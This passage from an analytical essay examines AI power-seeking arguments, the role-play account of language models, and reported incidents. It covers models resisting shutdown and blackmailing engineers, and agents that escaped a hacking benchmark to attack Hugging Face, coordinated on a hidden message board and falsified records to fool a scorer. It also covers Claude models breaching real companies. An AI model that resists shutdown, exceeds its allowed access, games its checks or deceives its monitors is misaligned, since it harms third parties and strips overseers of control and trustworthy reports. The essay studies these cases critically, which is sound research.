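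The exception is an agent that could gain absolute or near-absolute power. Whatever the agent's goals, absolute power would be at least as good as its other options, because it could use that power to bring about anything those options allowed. The theory is therefore most informative about the situation that most concerns people who worry about takeover.

Whether an agent should try to seize control still depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose it can get 90% of what it wants by cooperating with people. If seizing control would give it 100% but a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If people block most of its goals, so that cooperation gives it only 10% of what it wants, it has less to lose, and any chance above 10% is enough.

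Gallow's random desires are also unlike the goals of systems that companies would build. An agent that runs a factory or a research programme has work that takes time and needs resources, so staying switched on will help it more often than it helps Sia. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking. Whether an AI seeks power then depends on which goals training produces, and developers have some influence over that.

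### Too many options to search

Heylighen objects that no real system could be the tireless maximiser that these arguments describe. He is responding to Bostrom's thought experiment in which people tell a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything, including them, into paperclips. Heylighen argues that the AI could not find the best plan because there are far too many possible plans to compare.

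Chess already has too many. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world does not even have a fixed list of moves. Researchers call this the frame problem: a system has to work out what is relevant without first examining everything.

Heylighen thinks that an AI that set out to remove every obstacle to its goal would never finish planning, however intelligent it was. If the goal were making paperclips, the obstacles would include hurricanes, termites, software bugs and burrowing rodents. Replacing wooden parts with metal ones would solve the termite problem but create a new one, rust.

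This is a good argument against a perfect maximiser, and therefore against applying Turner and colleagues' theorem directly to real machines. But an agent can be dangerous without removing every obstacle, as long as it notices an important one, such as a person about to switch it off. Similarly, chess programs beat every grandmaster even though they can't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences.

Heylighen writes that language models avoid the frame problem by going straight to next steps that seem plausible in the context, based on what they have learned from human text. In a long project, plausible next steps include getting more money, wider access and more computing time, so on his own account an agent can find these steps without searching through all the alternatives.

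He replies that the same learning filters out monstrous steps. A language model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a sensible continuation. He also thinks that a truly intelligent system needs many values that keep one another in check. This argument resembles Thorstad's point about the bank, and it depends on the values a model learns from human writing and keeps through later training. The filter probably works best against plans that look monstrous from the start. Copying a file to a safer place or asking for more permissions looks like good practice, even when it makes an agent harder to stop.

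### Competition among AI systems

Zador and LeCun assume that AI systems do not evolve, but Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would shape them. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some differences help them survive and multiply, and offspring inherit those differences. AI systems differ, companies keep and copy the more successful ones, and new versions inherit much from old ones. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments into handing more and more decisions to AI systems, and he fears that the systems that spread will be deceptive and seek power.

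Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders let friendly, obedient dogs reproduce and often killed those that attacked people, so selection made many breeds less aggressive. Even when Lewontin's conditions are met, then, selection may or may not favour selfishness, depending on whether someone is choosing and what they want. Boudry and Friederich think AI development looks much more like breeding than like life in the wild, because people decide which systems to train, release and withdraw.

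Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers want safe flights, regulators impose standards, and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Flying became safer as the industry grew. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works.

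They answer that breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. This shows that people can select for behaviour they can see. It is less reassuring about behaviour they can't see, since some of the potatoes that breeders produced turned out to be poisonous.

A simple model shows how much depends on detection. Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use have some tendency that makes people less likely to shut them down, such as hiding their mistakes. In each round of copying and replacement, they multiply 10% faster than the others. If nobody removes them, their share after 100 rounds is

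(0.01 × 1.1¹⁰⁰) / (0.01 × 1.1¹⁰⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 99%

If developers detect and remove 5% of these agents in every round, the remaining ones still multiply faster than the other agents, because 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. If they remove 15%, the tendency dies out, because 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935. Developers have to catch more than about 9% of these agents in each round for the tendency to die out, but they don't have to find every one.

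This supports Boudry and Friederich as long as developers can recognise the tendency and want to remove it. But developers may keep a tendency that makes a product more useful, such as persistence, and buyers may not notice that it also makes an agent harder to stop. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing.

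A system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness arose. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but Omohundro and Bostrom give a different reason for deceiving people. An agent might hide its actions to protect a task that someone had given it, without valuing itself. Boudry and Friederich explicitly exclude this argument, known as instrumental convergence, from the scope of their paper, so their case against evolved selfishness doesn't answer it.

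Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computers, money and other resources. Selection would then favour whatever helped the systems spread, including resistance to being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own development, which would make blind selection matter less.

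In his more recent essay, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, as three researchers had proposed in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. He takes some comfort from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out the populations they live on, and suggests that tame AI systems could hunt down the feral ones. Heylighen also advises against letting agents copy themselves. He warns that if they needed electricity to make more copies, they might start competing with people for it.

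## What AI systems take over from human writing

Contrary to the evolutionary argument, a machine would not have to evolve before it behaved as if it feared death or wanted power. It could pick up such behaviour by copying people. A model that learns to continue human text has to learn how frightened, ambitious and deceitful people talk and act, as well as how kind and careful people do. If current AI imitates human thinking, which is the first premise of the imitation argument, we should expect it to show human motives too, at least in its behaviour. That premise therefore counts against the argument's conclusion that AI lacks the drives that make people dangerous.

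Knowing how a frightened person acts is different from acting like one. A historian, for example, can explain a tyrant's ambitions without sharing them. The most common explanation of how a language model goes from knowing how people act to acting like them is that it plays characters.

### How a model comes to play a character

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues gave the best-known early version of this account in *Role play with large language models* (2023). One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers a player's questions about it. If the player asks what the object is and then regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and his colleagues argued that a model likewise does not settle on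 one character when a conversation starts, but keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far.

According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a model learns during pretraining to predict text such as dialogue in novels and arguments on internet forums. The next words depend on who is speaking, so a model that predicts well has to simulate what many kinds of people and fictional robots would say next. Anthropic calls these simulated characters personas. It makes sense to ask what a persona wants, just as it does to ask what Hamlet wants, even though Hamlet isn't real.

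Developers then narrow the choice of character by writing the prompt as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's part. Later training adjusts how the model writes that part, for instance by rewarding helpful answers and discouraging harmful ones. According to Anthropic, this refines the assistant without changing its basic nature, which still comes from the human characters in the training text. For example, Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie".

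For a given stretch of text, the account amounts to a weighted sum:

p(next words) = Σ p(character) × p(next words, if that character is speaking)

Prompts and later training change the weights on the characters.

Developers only partly control which character they get. In a post about the assistant's personality, Anthropic admits that even the people who shape the assistant do not fully know who it is.

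### Human values in the training text

Heylighen finds it reassuring that models learn from people. He argues that language models learn facts and values from the same sentences, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. Many who fear a takeover accept this thesis, which is the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People mostly write what their readers will find acceptable. If a prompt begins "Killing innocent people is", the model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong", since hardly anyone writes that it is OK. Heylighen adds that models seem to have improved at moral reasoning as they improved at reasoning in general.

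Pretraining has also reassured some safety researchers. In 2019, researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. Leading systems at the time, such as AlphaGo Zero, learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and nobody knew how to teach them what people care about. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso has since left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He says that models trained on human text now understand human values "fairly innately".

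Safety requires more than understanding values, and Heylighen's example tests only whether a model can state them. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also act on them, using language models to generate thousands of scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful but the agent has a harmful option. In one, an AI summarising patient records for an overcrowded hospital could work faster by sending them to an outside service.

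When Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether such options were ethical, it approved of the harmful one in 3.25% of cases. It picked the harmful option in 13.5% of cases when it had to choose between a harmful and a harmless one, and took the harmful action in 20% when it worked as an agent with tools and the full details of the situation. Its answers to moral questions therefore made its conduct look much better than it was.

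Across 21 models, the average rate of harmful behavior was 20.9%, as judged by another language model. The agents almost never resorted to blackmail (0.3%), which fits Heylighen's view that human text steers models away from plans nearly everyone condemns. They did much worse in situations where people also make excuses for themselves. When they had a chance to leak sensitive data, they did so 41.5% of the time, and when they could deceive someone, 37%. Scenarios that tempted them to save effort produced more harm (26%) than those that threatened them with shutdown (15.8%). People often cut corners too, but training that rewards finished tasks could also teach models to do it, so these results don't show where the models learned it.

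### What else people write about

Heylighen says little about the parts of the training text that describe wrongdoing. Public documents usually condemn murder and fraud, but novels, court reports and histories describe in detail how people committed them and why. To show that natural selection gave humans a drive for dominance, Heylighen points to the coups and poisonings carried out by would-be Roman emperors and medieval kings. Much of what we know about those people comes from writing, and a model can learn from the same writing how to seize power.

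People have also written a great deal about AI. Boudry objects that stories like HAL 9000's give machines the instincts of animals, but a model trained on those stories can learn from them that an AI facing disconnection fights back. Anthropic lists HAL and the Terminator among the unwelcome associations that come with playing the role of an AI.

Critics of AI horror stories often say that the model is only playing a role. Quanta Magazine discusses a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the name Mary Brown and told it to hire someone online to help with a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. According to the article, this was a likely thing for Mary Brown to say because the internet is full of accounts of how hard captchas are for people who can't see well.

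That may well be where the lie came from, but the worker still received a false answer. An AI agent that plays a thief and has the password to a real account can steal real money, unlike an actor on stage. That is why Melanie Mitchell worries even about systems that are only role-playing.

Changing an agent's role can affect how often it does harm, even when the role isn't malicious. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight such personalities. The four they considered friendlier to safety, such as one that put the public first, took harmful actions in 17.6% of cases on average, compared with 21.8% for the other four, such as one that put itself first. The risk-taker had the highest rate, at 25.75%, compared with 17% for its cautious counterpart. The differences are modest, and even the most careful personalities did harm in about one case in six, so assigning a good character in the prompt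 was not enough to prevent harm.

### How one bad habit can spread

If training selects a character, teaching a model one bad habit might change its behaviour in general. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model further on insecure code, meaning code with weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

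After Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. On the role-play account, Claude learned what sort of assistant would cheat as well as how to cheat.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model at first gives 90% of the weight to an honest assistant, who cheats on 1% of tasks, and 10% to an unscrupulous one, who cheats on half of them. After one example of cheating, the weight on the unscrupulous assistant should be

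(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

Now suppose that the instructions had asked the assistant to cheat, and that either character would comply 90% of the time. The same calculation gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.10

so the example says nothing about which character is at work. Real training adjusts a network's weights over many examples and does not carry out this sum, but Anthropic's remedy worked as the calculation would suggest. When the researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training, Claude no longer expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

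The remedy is good evidence for the role-play account because the model learned to cheat in both cases, and only what the cheating implied about the assistant changed. The account also makes reward hacking look more serious, because an agent that learns to tamper with its tests may also become less trustworthy in situations unrelated to tests.

### Training with stories and reasons

Developers can also use human-like characters to improve a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats, rather than training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour. When the model acted as an agent with tools,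 it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the character called Claude more than it had improved the model's idea of AIs in general.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore had a language model write new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to act and why. None of the stories was written to match the test dilemmas, and many of the later ones described difficult everyday conversations in which the AI stayed calm and set sensible limits. The researchers trained models on these stories and on documents about the constitution, then on a general set of chats. In the best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

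Kutasov and colleagues think the models most likely learned their bad expectations from science fiction. The experiment is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because it added good stories without removing the bad ones, and good stories might help whatever the source of the problem.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour over three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, so the explanations seem to account for most of the improvement.

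In the most efficient training data, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the AI itself faced no temptation. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of refusals with reasons, reducing misbehaviour to about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

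Training a model on advice to users about matters such as copyright disputes affected whether it would blackmail an engineer when acting as an agent. The two tasks have little in common on the surface, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model only repeats patterns it has seen. We would expect it if the model's behavior in both tasks depended on the same character.

### How far good conduct carries over

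Seven months later, the Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The results in *Teaching Claude Why* partly support this. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Training on the stories and the advice carried over better to new situations, but Kutasov and colleagues tested it mainly on smaller models and a limited set of dilemmas.

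Some evidence also suggests that a model can learn a character without fully adopting it. Models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what the model itself believed. The gap remained even in Opus 4.5. This is what one would expect if Claude were one of several characters the model could still play, though the gap might reflect only the wording of the questions.

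Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to tell which character it is playing. Kutasov and colleagues could see models considering blackmail in their written reasoning. Lindsey warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor activity inside the network directly.

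### Whether likeness to people makes AI safer

Resembling people probably makes language models safer than equally capable systems trained only to maximize a score. Developers can build on what a model has learned from millions of accounts of cruelty and kindness, and they can improve its conduct with stories and explanations that AlphaGo Zero could not have used. This comparison is partly guesswork, because nobody has built a general AI agent without human text. But the imitation argument compares AI with a tool that has no motives, and a system that can act out resentment or ambition is more dangerous than such a tool.

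In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), writes that most current models seem pretty well aligned. He would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection more than what an average person would want after the same reflection. But he remains very worried about future models.

An AI system with far more power than an average person might need to be morally better than one. Most people behave well partly because others can stop them, and rulers whom nobody could stop have often behaved badly. A kind system could also disobey. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. People often admire whistleblowers, and a model could learn that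 admiration from them. Geoffrey Hinton fears that a well-meaning system might take control to get good things done, which would not require any human vice.

Future systems may also resemble people less. Anthropic says that the amount of training after pretraining grew substantially during 2025 and expects it to keep growing. The company does not know whether this training gives models goals beyond those of the characters they play. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training, the behaviour that earns high scores may come to shape the model more than human writing does. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but this further training rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

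## What tests and incidents show about AI acting against instructions

When an AI system lies to someone or avoids being switched off, what that shows depends on how far people had asked it to. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal no matter what and it does, they learn that it follows instructions well. They learn more about what it does without being asked if it breaks into another company's computers during a task that did not call for it. There is evidence of both kinds, and some in between.

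### Two staged tests

On American television and in The New York Times, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told the story of GPT-4's lie about the captcha. In his version, GPT-4 turned to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, after it failed to solve the puzzle itself. In an April 2026 article for Quanta Magazine, Amanda Gefter compared his version with the transcripts. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had told GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with a captcha-solving service. Besides the false name, they had given it a credit card and told it that it already had a TaskRabbit account. They dealt with the worker on its behalf and prompted GPT-4 when it lost track of the task.

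The idea of hiring someone therefore did not come from GPT-4. But Gefter quotes no instruction to claim poor eyesight, so that lie seems to have come from the model. She mainly objects that OpenAI's published account of the test left out the prompts and the help, and she suspects that frightening stories make good advertising.

Gefter's second example is a story Geoffrey Hinton told at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. He said that researchers had told a chatbot they were going to replace it, then discovered that it had copied itself to another server. Hinton concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Gefter looked at the transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a made-up company email saying that the company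 had dropped this goal and would shut the model down. The email also explained how the model might copy itself.

Gefter is right that this is not evidence that the model wants to survive. People gave it the goal, and it could pursue that goal only if it kept running. She concludes that we have no reason to fear AI tricking people to avoid shutdown, unless we tell it to. That is a large exception, because a careless or malicious user could write the same prompt. She does not report how often either behaviour occurs, so the two stories show only that a model can act this way.

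The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how a model behaves. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that when a Google DeepMind team removed the language stressing the goal from tests of this kind, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The team added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

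Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz got a different result when they put another model in danger instead of the one being tested. Their prompts did not stress the importance of any goal, yet Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of an AI with which it had a history of friendly dealings. Self-preservation can't explain this. A model could have learned from human writing that people protect their friends, but the researchers had also made the friendship part of the test.

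### Models that interfered with being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would resist being shut down during a more ordinary task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fullest version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told each one partway through that requesting another problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

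The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its work, it still resisted 67% of the time. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence about catastrophes. Continuing the maths would have harmed nobody, the experiment used a single task, and one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown. These are good reasons not to generalise from the numbers. However, a user who tells a system to let itself be shut down would normally expect it to obey, even if the user hasn't said that this instruction outranks all others.

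Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were simply unsure what people wanted. The models had to finish the maths and also accept a shutdown that would prevent it, and nobody had clearly told them which took priority. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes the team's similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions.

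| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Its next request would shut it down | 7% |
| The same, with an instruction at the start to allow any shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown came before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that they would wipe it and install a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

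The 7% looks worse than it is, because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its answers first. But some of the failures in the second row were attempts to disable the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when given the clearer instructions, in 500 runs of each version.

The model's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the failures in the first version and 89% of those in the second. One investigator compares this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the puzzle was to get around the announcement.

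A perfect record over 1,000 runs still leaves room for rare failures. If a model resisted once in every 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing no case at all in 1,000 runs would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A company that ran the same model a million times could expect about 1,000 cases. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that more runs might reveal failures and that resistance might return in a different setting.

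Some readers of the post doubted that the instructions had been so unclear. One asked whether a student would try to hide their pen during a maths quiz if the teacher had said to let anyone who came in take it. Another argued that clearer instructions fix only one case at a time, and that a model which resists shutdown to finish its task is reasoning just as people who fear a takeover expect.

This second objection seems right to me. The experiment is good evidence against a survival instinct, which Palisade's researchers say they never claimed to have found. It fits well with survival as an instrumental goal, because the models resisted when shutdown would interrupt their task and complied once they had finished it. Encouragingly, the models put a clear instruction from a person ahead of the task.

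The results of another test are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the DeepMind post, most of the models resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the researchers said the replacement would have the same aims. Anthropic suspected that this came partly from a desire for self-preservation and partly from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup, but could not tell how much each contributed.

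### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it had also made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and left off the safeguards it uses in its public products.

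OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail.

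The agents went far beyond that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they turned an internal service for downloading software into a message board, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found publicly exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts. Over the next few days, agents used these details and other previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

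OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May, and one of the company's teams noticed some of this late that month. When the agents' activity crashed the download service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and unintentionally erased the agents' message board. The people in charge of the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. New agents had set up another board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found out four days later that its own agents were responsible.

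METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Most of the launched agents therefore took no part, but this is only mildly reassuring, because more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it.

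### What the agents were after

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. METR and Redwood later found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

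OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

Impossible tasks drove much of this. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

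(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. On an impossible task, honest work and giving up both score 0. Cheating with even a 2% chance of being marked correct has an expected score of 0.02, so training for a high score favours cheating. If correctly reporting that the task was impossible scored 0.5, cheating would have a higher expected score only if it had a better than even chance of success. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising broken tasks or stopping safely. This requires identifying which tasks are broken, which even ExploitGym's creators could not always do.

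Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but might still lead to a solution. Another held back because its instructions did not cover real systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission. A few refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

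Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. The board's organisers looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to try risky experiments. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs this way while sending back information about the scorer. An agent with a strong survival instinct would probably not have agreed. But these agents had also stopped working on the task OpenAI gave them and were serving a group that OpenAI had not known existed.

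Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR and Redwood found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts they studied were interested in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries they found were small trials. In their written reasoning, the agents discussed deceiving only the automatic scorer, though a false record would mislead people too. METR and Redwood are cautious about their findings because they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts.

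### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models entered real companies' systems. The company disclosed a fourth in September. In each case, Claude's task was to find a flag in a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude had no instructions about which systems it could attack, and it did not have to break out of its test environment.

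In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

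In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped once it realised that the target was real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

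Such cases were rare. The first three came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate may understate the risk, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and many may not have had a working connection. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

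The company reached this view by editing what the models could see and rerunning them from points partway through the incidents. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

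Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to conceal what they had done. But Mythos 5 was still not easy to catch. When Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor also accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated.

Newer models commit severely harmful acts less often, but the rate is still high. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 committed such an act about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

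### Bad engineering or misaligned models

Yann LeCun was criticizing the engineering when he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. The Berkeley computer scientist Michael Jordan also blames bad engineering. OpenAI, by contrast, called its models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

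OpenAI's findings partly support LeCun, since better engineering would probably have prevented the incident. The monitoring system the company now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest case.

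But a leaky test environment explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried. If an examiner asks an apprentice locksmith to open one practice lock, and the apprentice burgles the examiner's office to find the marking scheme, the apprentice has not done exactly what the examiner asked, even if the office lock was poor. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* similarly argues that, to get a higher apparent score, the models broke both the letter and the spirit of their instructions.

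LeCun's description fits Anthropic's incidents better. Claude was instructed to attack a target, with no limits on where it could look. But a person who saw that the target was a real company would normally have stopped to ask. Anthropic's word "reckless" seems fair for a system that saw this and continued.

The two explanations also point to different remedies. If the problem lies only in the test environment, companies can fix it with stronger containment. If training has made models inclined to cheat, the containment has to hold against increasingly capable models that try to get around it, including in ordinary use, where an agent needs access to real systems to be useful. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training then rewarded it.

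Gary Marcus, who thinks language models are poor imitators, does not find the incident harmless either. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he writes that we can expect more incidents of this type. The incident also fits poorly with Gefter's suspicion that frightening stories are marketing, because Hugging Face detected the attack and made it public before OpenAI knew who was behind it.

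### What kind of goals these were

None of these cases is good evidence that an AI formed a goal of its own. The agents' aims came from tasks that people had set or habits that training had rewarded. The most likely exception is the work that OpenAI's agents did for one another, which nobody had assigned. But OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on other tasks, and it thinks the habit carried over.

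The Hugging Face attack shows unintended goals. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit certain weaknesses, but hundreds of agents instead tried to fool a scorer. In Anthropic's cases, the models pursued the intended goal of finding the flag but took actions they shouldn't have to reach it.

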